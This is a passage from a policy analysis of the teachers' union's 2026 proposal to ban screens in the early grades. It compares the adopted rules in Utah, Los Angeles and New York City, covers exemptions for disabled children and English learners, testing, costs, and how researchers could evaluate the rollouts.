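The union objects to uncontrolled experiments, so it could have asked districts to choose at random which schools would start the ban first. Weingarten's plan includes a research consortium that could compare those schools with the rest, but she did not connect it to the ban. Her next sentence was that "we need to take stock so we can do what we know is right", which implies that she considered the answer mostly known already.

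### What changed in the fall essay

*Tapping the Brakes on Devices*, Weingarten's essay in the fall issue of the journal Democracy, repeats long stretches of the speech almost word for word. In the passage on test scores, she keeps Horvath's analysis and the caveat about correlation, but omits the speech's next sentence, which said that the Education Scorecard "identifies the same correlation", and goes on to attention spans. AFT's *Where We Stand*, a shortened version of the speech in the summer issue of American Educator, does not mention the Scorecard either, but it also drops the material on attention, so the Scorecard may have been cut there for length.

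Whatever the reason, both passages are better without the sentence, because the Scorecard's summary does not name school devices as a cause. The essay is also more careful about smaller details. It dates the teacher survey to 2025 and calls it international, so readers can tell that the 3,000 teachers were not all American. It also changes the share of children in public schools from the speech's 90 percent to "over 80 percent". But the passage on scores now relies on Horvath's analysis alone.

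### Teachers, and the companies' allies

The teachers who commented publicly on the speech talked mostly about AI, and the two cited here did not address tablets in first grade. Leah Van Dassor, president of the St. Paul teachers' union, told Sparks she would welcome tools that made her job faster as long as people still made the important decisions. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, worries that students rely on AI before they have learned to think critically, but agrees with Weingarten that schools need to work with the companies and teach students to use it.

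The July convention is better evidence of support within the union, but Sparks reported that delegates approved the screen ban together with limits on AI, protections in labor contracts and a tax on AI developers. A delegate who cared only about job security had good reason to vote for the whole package. Weingarten wrote in June that local leaders planned to use the plan in contract talks, and that some districts had already cited it as a reason for change.

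The most direct objection to strict limits from an ed-tech organization came from Richard Culatta, head of ISTE+ASCD, which promotes technology in teaching. In an interview about the wider backlash a month after the speech (Klein, 2026, *Tech Backlash Prompts Responses From Leader of Top Ed-Tech Group*), he said that schools should not use technology everywhere and all the time, but that limits should be based on quality, "not based on the clock". He blamed schools that had handed out devices during the pandemic faster than they prepared teachers to use them.

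For the early grades, the emphasis on quality fits the research, since some apps and digital books teach children well and others do not. Culatta went too far when he added that time limits are harmful. His example, a severely dyslexic high school senior who said he would have dropped out without technology, justifies an exemption but not unlimited use in kindergarten. Quality is also harder to enforce than a time limit, because a principal can see whether the tablets are out but not whether the programs are any good.

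Culatta's organization, ISTE+ASCD, has an interest in the outcome. Google promised it $10 million in 2024 to support training in AI skills, according to *An Uncomfortable Union*, a newsletter essay critical of ed tech. Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the partners of the Consortium for School Networking, which argues that technology used "with intention and balance" can help teachers adapt lessons to different children. The AFT has also received money from Microsoft, so it is in a weak position to dismiss either group for its ties to tech companies.

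### Disability advocates

In Michigan Public's *Screens are leaving schools fast* (2026), an NPR report from the week after the speech, Lindsay Jones called many proposals to limit screens "a very blunt instrument". Jones, who runs CAST, a nonprofit that works to make classrooms accessible, was talking about state laws rather than the AFT's plan. Many of the more than 8 million American students with disabilities use devices to read, write or take notes. Jones considers an exemption for them the bare minimum, and complained that lawmakers had moved so fast that schools had only the summer to work out the details.

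An exemption can also make a child stand out. Soraya Martin, a California ninth grader with dyslexia, attends a school that locks phones away, but her legally binding education plan allows her to use hers for notes. She told NPR that she feels singled out whenever she has to ask for it, and that some of her teachers don't know about the arrangement. A first grader with the only tablet in the room would stand out at least as much and be less able to explain why she has it.

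Andrew Kahn of Understood, a support organization for people with learning differences, told EdSurge that these tools can also help students who have no formal plan (*Amid School Techlash, Accessibility Advocates Worry About Exclusion*, 2026). This matters even more for young children, because many six-year-olds who will turn out to have dyslexia have only just begun learning to read and have no diagnosis yet. Weingarten's "compelling reason" and the July resolution's "other compelling educational needs" are both broad enough to include these children, but an adult would have to notice the need and speak up.

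In *The equity blind spot in school screen-time policies*, Stewart (2026) warned that uniform device rules, enforced at the discretion of staff, could deepen racial inequalities, particularly for Black students. The AFT's exception also leaves much to discretion, so parents who know how to argue with a school could get a tablet for their child while a classmate with the same need goes without.

### Crude tools and unusual allies

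Rick Hess, who writes about education policy at the American Enterprise Institute, called bans and restrictions "crude tools." He thought the backlash was clumsy but understandable, because technology companies and enthusiastic district leaders had spent years dismissing skeptics. He was struck that the industry's supporters were only now agreeing that they should demand evidence, after schools had spent billions. In the same exchange, Mehta said Americans tend to swing between extremes, seeing AI as about to reinvent schools one week and as a danger to child development the next.

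Hess convincingly explains why parents and politicians support bans, but distrust of the companies selling classroom technology does not make a crude rule work better. Weingarten has responded to such criticism by saying she wants to "get the balance right", but her plan would remove almost all screens below third grade.

The issue has brought her unlikely allies. Hess noted that she and Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, were both opposing the technology companies. AMAC's *Everyone agrees schools are drowning kids in screens*, from a conservative organization for older Americans, attacks her record on pandemic school closures but allows that she and her critics might agree about screens. Agreement between such opponents suggests that the demand is politically viable, but it doesn't add to the evidence about school laptops.

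### The parents' place in the plan

Parents had been organizing against school devices before the union took up the cause. The group Schools Beyond Screens began in 2025 with fewer than a dozen parents in Los Angeles and has since grown to thousands of parents and educators nationwide, its policy director, Kate Brody, told Axios. She said support from some teachers helped. Weingarten says parents have expressed "support and appreciation" for her plan.

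Jones and Beam, who study family technology policy at Georgetown University and have young children, pointed out that Weingarten said in the speech that parents must have "a real say" but left them out of the plan's ten points. The sixth point would let educators make decisions about classroom technology, but no point does the same for parents. Jones and Beam noted that the White House's AI framework also omits parental consent, and doubted that parents were ready to leave such decisions entirely to institutions.

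The union's closest thing to a reply came from its talks with the companies. According to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), Microsoft accepted a 30-page standard on 9 September 2026 that bars it from training AI models on student data, with an exception for certain safety data, and requires plain-language explanations for families. Districts could add the terms to their contracts from 1 November. OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating when Microsoft signed. AFT announced that the agreement "Hands Parents and Educators Control", but its own summary leaves schools to decide when and how to use AI and promises families information. The summary includes no right for parents to refuse a first grader's tablet or to insist on keeping one.

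## April to December 2026: the rules adopted, and what their exceptions must cover

Several states had passed laws on classroom screens before Weingarten spoke on 27 May 2026, and the Los Angeles school board had voted to take devices away from its youngest students. New York City adopted its policy in September. The rules in Utah, Los Angeles and New York City are all less strict than the AFT's "no screens". The clearest difference is that they let young children take tests on a computer.

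### Rules that came before the speech

Alabama's law of 4 March requires two state departments to write screen-time standards for early childhood education and to train staff in them, according to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. The law deals mostly with prekindergarten and child care. By 1 May, Tennessee and Virginia had also passed laws on technology in teaching or testing, according to OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026).

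Utah's law, signed on 18 March, comes closest to the AFT's demand. Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) requires the State Board of Education to write a model policy that prohibits screen time in class from kindergarten through third grade, one grade further than the AFT asked. Children may still use screens for an introduction to the state's computer science standards, and to prepare for and take standards tests.

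Utah counts time on a device as screen time only if it does not involve "instruction, guidance, or interaction with" a teacher or another staff member. A first grader's time on a phonics app counts if she is alone, but not if the teacher sits down and helps her. The law doesn't specify how much help is enough, so it is unclear whether the time counts when a teacher assigns the app and then walks past twice. Even so, this definition fits the union's complaint about children alone with devices better than the union's own wording does.

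The law also requires districts to make sure, before a school uses a device or program, that it has significant educational value and no features that distract from learning. But the standard of proof is loose, since "evidence, data, or demonstrated educational value" will do, and a company's own case study might pass. Districts may also amend the model policy, as long as their grade-by-grade rules have a similar structure.

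The Los Angeles school board voted on 21 April to end student device use by the "youngest learners" and to publish a report on all existing classroom technology contracts, L.A. Unified announced. K-12 Dive (2026) reported that the ban would cover students through first grade and that staff had until June to propose time limits for older students. Weingarten cited this vote in support of her plan, so any influence ran from Los Angeles to the union.

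### Los Angeles and New York City set their limits

The Los Angeles board approved the detailed policy on 23 June, with six votes in favor and one member recused because he owns Google stock. Dale and Yu (2026) list the limits. From August, children from preschool through first grade get no time on district devices. From November, second and third graders may use them for 20 minutes a day or 100 minutes a week, and fourth and fifth graders for 30 minutes a day or 150 a week, homework included. K-12 Dive reported a limit of 60 minutes a day for grades 2 to 5, but Good Morning America's *LA school district approves new screen time limits for students* confirms the lower figures. The board lowered several limits by amendment, which may explain the difference.

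This rule is fairly mild for second graders. The typical first or second grader in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a Chromebook for 25 minutes a day, so a 20-minute cap would cut that use by a fifth. The cap also allows almost twice as much weekly practice as students got in the typical trial of reading and math apps. Kindergartners lose that practice entirely, although the trials found gains at least as large for the youngest children as for older ones.

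New York City announced its policy on 2 September, eight days before school started. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows no "1:1 screen time", meaning a child's direct use of a computer or tablet, from the city's program for two-year-olds through second grade. It recommends at most 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Teachers may still use computers, tablets and smartboards to teach the class or a small group, so they may project a picture book, a case the AFT left open. The city's press release, NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), mentions only "restricted" individual screen time for the youngest grades.

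The city stops at the same grade as the AFT, and its focus on individual devices matches what the union's New York affiliate had requested. The unions may have had some influence, but Chalkbeat's *NYC back to school* (2026) traces the policy to a groundswell of parents. Stopping at second grade also has a practical reason that Weingarten did not give in her speech. State tests begin in third grade and are increasingly digital, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

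New York's exceptions are broad. They include tests, assistive technology, remote-learning days and "centrally approved instruction", such as e-books, robotics, coding and simulations. This last exception is not limited to older grades, so if officials approved a reading program for kindergarten, the ban would become a list of permitted products. That could work well if the list were short and the products good, but the city's standard review currently checks only privacy and security. The mayor's office promises a wider review that would also consider evidence of learning.

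| | AFT demand, May 2026 | Utah | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades with no screens | Prekindergarten to 2 | Kindergarten to 3 | Preschool to 1 | Age two to grade 2 |
| Minutes in the next grades | No limit named | No limit named | 20 a day in grades 2–3, 30 in grades 4–5 | 30 a day in grades 3–5 (recommended) |
| What the rule covers | "Screens", undefined | Devices used in class without a teacher's involvement | District-issued devices | A child's own use of a computer or tablet |
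| Online tests | Banned | Allowed, as is preparing for them | Allowed if the district or state requires them | Allowed, including screening tests |
| Main exemptions | A "compelling reason", such as special needs | Disability plans, online schools, some schools on tribal land | Disability plans, the district's virtual academy | Disability plans, English learners' tools, centrally approved instruction |
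| Enforcement | None named | State can withhold some technology funds | Software records minutes; the board reviews the rules yearly | Mostly left to schools |
| Start | None named | District policies due before 1 July 2027 | August 2026; November for grades 2–5 | 10 September 2026 |

Vermont's Act 72 does not belong in this table, although Jones and Beam list it among laws that restrict screens in schools. The law, signed in June 2025, requires schools to ban phones and other personal devices, such as smartwatches, from arrival to dismissal, according to VTDigger's *Vermont just became the latest state to ban cellphones in the classroom* (2025). School-owned tablets are not personal devices, so the ban hardly affects kindergarten lessons. Other states could still copy the statute's exceptions for disabled and homeless students.

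Baltimore City Schools' guidance for 2026–27 recommends how long children from prekindergarten through second grade should use devices in each subject. It also restricts the use of devices for assessment, which partly matches the union's position on tests. Newsday reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul was exploring limits for younger students in the state.

Other states were considering very different limits. By late May, Axios had counted at least 16 states with bills on classroom technology. That spring, MultiState described bills in Iowa and Oklahoma that would have capped digital instruction at 60 minutes a day through fifth grade, and one in Kansas that would have banned digital devices in the same grades. Judging by the Cambridge data, a 60-minute cap would change little for most children below third grade.

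### Tests for children who cannot read yet

At the AFT's July convention, delegates made opposition to screens and online tests in the early grades official union policy. They also voted unanimously to seek funding for literacy screening from preschool through third grade, Sparks reported. The two decisions are compatible only if adults give the screening tests in person to children below third grade.

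Federal law doesn't require yearly reading and math tests until third grade, so the dispute is about other tests. Many states require schools to check young children for reading difficulties, including signs of dyslexia. Since 2025–26, California has required these checks every year from kindergarten through second grade. The state has approved some tests that an adult gives and others that children take on a device. Los Angeles therefore has to check its first graders but doesn't have to use tablets.

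Two widely used screening tests, DIBELS and Acadience Reading, were designed for a teacher to give to one child at a time. The child names letters, breaks words into sounds or reads aloud from a printed page, usually for a minute per task, while the teacher marks errors. Star Early Literacy and i-Ready run on a computer or tablet, so a whole class can take them at once.

Federal law also requires a yearly English-proficiency test for every English learner from kindergarten up. Most states use ACCESS, a test from the WIDA consortium. The kindergarten version has traditionally been given on paper to one child at a time, and it takes about 45 minutes. From first grade, most children take ACCESS on a computer, although WIDA has also offered a paper version. The state chooses the test and its format, so a school that wants paper may have to persuade the state.

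Testing children individually takes a teacher longer. Schools commonly screen three times a year. For a class of 24, the time depends on how long each child needs, including the walk to and from the teacher's table:

| Minutes per child | One round | Three rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 20 | 8 hours | 24 hours |

Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for a short reading screener. If six of the 24 children are English learners and each needs another 45 minutes once a year, that adds 4.5 hours, bringing the total to 16.5 hours. That is about 1.5 percent of the teacher's time in a school year of 180 days with six hours of teaching a day. A substitute at $200 a day could cover those hours for about $550 per class, or $23 per child.

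That seems manageable, and the teacher hears each child's mistakes. A paper test also avoids measuring how well a six-year-old handles a mouse. But teachers vary in how strictly they score, while a computer applies the same rule to every child.

Keeping the other 23 children busy during those hours is a harder problem. Many teachers would hand out tablets. A ban that ends online tests without paying for another adult in the room would take away that usual solution just when the teacher needs it most. The money the delegates want for literacy screening could pay for that adult.

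Utah's exception for test preparation is harder to defend than its exception for tests, because a screening test takes a few minutes while practice can go on for weeks. A school could let first graders work alone on a practice program for much of the winter and still comply with the rule.

### Children with disabilities

A district's screen rule cannot override a disabled child's legal right to a device. Under the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a team that includes the child's parents and teachers writes an individualized education program (IEP) and reviews it at least once a year. The team must consider whether the child needs assistive technology, such as a tablet that speaks for a child who cannot. If the plan includes a device, the district must provide it free to the family. Children who need accommodations but no special teaching can get similar protection through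 a 504 plan, under another federal law.

New York City Public Schools acknowledges that it must provide assistive devices regardless of its screen policy. An official gave Chalkbeat the example of eye-tracking technology that lets students with cerebral palsy type. Los Angeles and Utah also exempt screen use under an IEP or a 504 plan.

The rules differ for children who have no plan yet. Utah's exemption refers only to the two kinds of plan, as does the exemption for Los Angeles's youngest students described in LAist's *LAUSD's youngest students will start a screen-free school year*. New York also protects tools that support communication "outside of mandates". The difference matters because getting a plan takes time. Unless a state sets its own deadline, a school has 60 days from a parent's consent to evaluate the child. If the child qualifies for special education, the school has another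 30 days to hold a meeting to write the plan. A first grader whose parents consent on 1 October might wait until the end of December. Under a one-to-one program, she could have used a read-aloud tool in the meantime without anyone's permission. A district could close this gap by letting teachers lend a device during the evaluation.

A general ban can also make the one child who still has a tablet stand out. Schools can reduce this effect by keeping a few tablets for teacher-led lessons, a use that New York allows and Utah does not count as screen time. Los Angeles sets student device time at zero, so its schools have less room to do this.

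The April resolution in Los Angeles asked officials to consider a student's disability category when setting limits, K-12 Dive reported. Individual plans are a better basis for limits, because one six-year-old with autism may need a tablet to speak while another may find it hard to put one down.

### English learners and children without a computer at home

English learners have a weaker legal claim to a particular device, because federal civil rights law requires schools to help them take part in lessons but largely lets districts choose how. New York exempts the tools they need, such as the Hello App, which the city's Education Department created to help them communicate with teachers.

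Utah's list of exemptions does not mention English learners, but its definition of screen time leaves out some of their use of translation apps. Time a child spends using an app to talk with the teacher does not count, because the child is interacting with the teacher, but time spent using it alone to understand a worksheet does. The main exceptions LAist lists for Los Angeles do not mention English learners either. A sentence allowing translation whenever a child needs it to follow a lesson would remove the doubt in the Utah and Los Angeles rules and in the AFT's own text.

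For children without a computer at home, school may be the only place to learn to use one. Stephanie Levinson, who has taught at San Fernando Elementary in Los Angeles for 28 years, raised money for classroom laptops and tablets before they were common in the district. Most of her students come from low-income families. She asked LAist how children who have never learned to type could avoid being at a disadvantage.

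The limits still leave time to teach typing before the first state tests. A New York third grader who uses a device for 30 minutes on each of the roughly 130 school days before a spring test would get about 65 hours of device time. A Los Angeles second grader with 100 minutes a week would get 60 hours over a 36-week school year. Ten of those hours would allow a good deal of typing and mouse practice, but schools would have to set them aside, and children with a computer at home would still have had years more practice.

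Los Angeles no longer issues devices for home use automatically, but families of students of any age can request one. At the June board meeting, Mireya Garcia, whose household has only one computer, said she did not want the children to lose tools that help them read. The district's analysts warned that the policy could set back efforts to close the digital divide. They also noted that access to a device does not improve results without an adult supervising, and that families differ in how much supervision they can provide.

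Utah's model policy must prohibit children through sixth grade from taking school devices home. It must also prohibit homework that requires the internet or school technology, so that a child without a computer can do the same homework as everyone else. Los Angeles only encourages teachers to assign work off the screen. A request form helps only parents who know about it and have time to fill it in, so schools that assign online homework should offer the device without waiting for a request.

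### Contracts already signed, and other costs

A ban on a software program does not end the district's contract, so the district pays full price until the contract expires or the company agrees to a lower one. Suppose a district pays $10 per student each year for a reading program for 6,000 children, spread evenly from kindergarten through fifth grade. If the program is banned through second grade, $30,000 of the $60,000 annual bill pays for licenses nobody may use. That expense is no reason to keep children on the program. Utah's districts have more than a year between the law's passage and their own deadline, so they can let some contracts run out.

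New York has dealt with existing contracts mainly through its separate ban on student-facing AI, which applies through eighth grade. Chalkbeat reported that officials were disabling AI features in 38 products with citywide contracts, and would stop using any product whose AI could not be switched off. Officials did not publish a list of the products. One of them is Amira, a digital reading tutor that 222 schools use. Its maker had asked the city how the policy would affect it. City officials also named Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's reading curriculum, but the company said the curriculum has no student-facing AI.

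An inventory could have prevented this confusion. The Los Angeles board asked for one in April, including an itemized list of what the district and each school had bought for one-to-one use. New York officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their 1,600 schools used.

The direct costs in Los Angeles look small. Dale and Yu report that laptop carts would cost $4.25 million once, if every elementary classroom wants one, and that software to record minutes and block content would cost $1 million a year. The software would cost less than $2.50 a year for each of the more than 400,000 students. The district had not spent any of this money when LAist reported on its preparations for August.

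Those figures leave out whatever replaces the screens. Armaghan Khan, a middle school science teacher in Los Angeles, estimated that about three quarters of classwork had been on screens, according to Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026). Some of it was simulated experiments, which Khan relied on because the school has a lab but no lab budget. First graders need cheaper materials, such as books and counting blocks, but also an adult nearby. Utah's law requires districts to train staff, monitor compliance and plan for students who struggle to learn through technology, but legislators appropriated no money.

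### The first weeks

Most Los Angeles teachers returned to their classrooms on 10 August, two days before the students. Levinson, who was to teach a combined class of first and second graders, told LAist during the summer that she had received no guidance since the June vote. In earlier years she had some children use learning programs such as ABCmouse while she taught others in small groups. The new policy takes away the first graders' devices but allows the second graders in the same room some time on theirs. Levinson said it was stressful to plan her days without knowing what the district would require.

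By mid-September, teachers in the district were struggling to change how they taught and managed their classes, according to LAist's *How LAUSD teachers are adapting to accommodate screen time policy* (2026). Andrés Chait, the superintendent, had warned in July that not every change would be visible on the first day, and Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, told NPR that this would be a transition year.

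The tracking software collects data for officials to examine at the end of the year, but it will not shut a device off when a student reaches the limit. Rocío Rivas, the board's vice president, worried that schools would count minutes and audit classrooms instead of looking at what children learn. This is less of a problem in the grades with no screen time, because a principal can see at a glance whether the tablets are out. To check a 20-minute limit, schools need a record of each child's screen time, and somebody has to subtract tests and other exempt uses.

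Most districts cannot produce such a record. CoSN's *From Screen Time Mandates to Purposeful Technology Policies and Guidance* (2026) warns that few have systems that cleanly measure each student's instructional minutes across every program. CoSN has technology companies among its partners and prefers rules about purpose to rules about minutes, but its members run these systems, so the warning should be taken seriously. CoSN also expects that if a rule is too broad, some teachers and students will turn to unapproved apps and personal devices, which would protect children less than a managed school tablet does.

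New York officials set out no clear means of enforcement. Michael Mulgrew, head of the city's AFT-affiliated teachers' union, feared that schools and individual teachers would have to work out afterwards whether what they use fits the policy. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels described the limits for grades 3 to 8 as guidelines and told reporters, "The idea is not to go around and say you're at 31 minutes." The city's rule for second grade and below is a ban, but principals and superintendents are responsible for checking both the ban and the limits.

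Some parents welcomed the rule. Julia Jackson, who has four children in fourth and fifth grade in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that she could now point to it when her children ask for devices. If many parents do the same, a school policy could reduce screen time at home, where children usually spend far more time on screens than in class. Nickel Douglas, whose daughter is also in fourth grade, was disappointed and thought the girl learned more on a laptop. Both parents' children are older than those the AFT's demand covers.

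### Which rollouts researchers could evaluate

To measure a ban's effects, researchers need similar children who come under it at different times or not at all. They can't make that comparison within New York City's schools, because the ban began in all of them on the same day. A coalition of educators, parents, students and experts will deliver recommendations in April 2027, only seven months later, and its main task is to assess the AI moratorium and the high school AI pilots.

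Los Angeles staggered its policy by grade. From August to November, first graders had no devices while second graders had no cap on device use, so researchers could compare each grade's reading gains that fall with its gains the fall before. If first graders gained 10 points in 2025 and 9 in 2026, for example, while second graders gained 8 both times, the ban might explain the one-point drop in first graders' gains. But the comparison covers only about three months, while teachers were still adjusting, and anything else new in first grade that fall would distort it.

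Researchers could also compare schools that used tablets heavily before the ban with schools that used them little, as the study of Florida's phone ban did with phones. That would require usage data from before August 2026, and in the summer the district had not yet bought the new tracking software. Records from individual programs such as ABCmouse might supply some of the missing data.

Utah has the most promising rollout. The state board had to post its model policy before 1 December 2026, and each district must adopt that policy or its own version before 1 July 2027. Districts must send their finished policies to the state, so the state will have a central record of what each district changed. Horvath had no such record when he tried to date each state's move to digital schooling. Utah's ban also covers third grade, the first year of state testing, so scores should be available soon after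 the ban takes effect.

The weakness is that districts choose their own dates. Those that move early may have keener teachers or more worried parents, and if most wait for the deadline, nearly all will start together in August 2027. It would help if the board asked for volunteers to start early and chose among them at random. The law requires the board to evaluate its requirements for classroom technology, but doesn't require it to compare children with and without screens.

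In Los Angeles the full effect will take longer to appear. Children who were in first grade in the fall of 2026 will take the state's third-grade tests in the spring of 2029, after one year without school devices. Those who entered transitional kindergarten, the year before kindergarten, that fall will have had three such years, but they will not take the tests until the spring of 2031.
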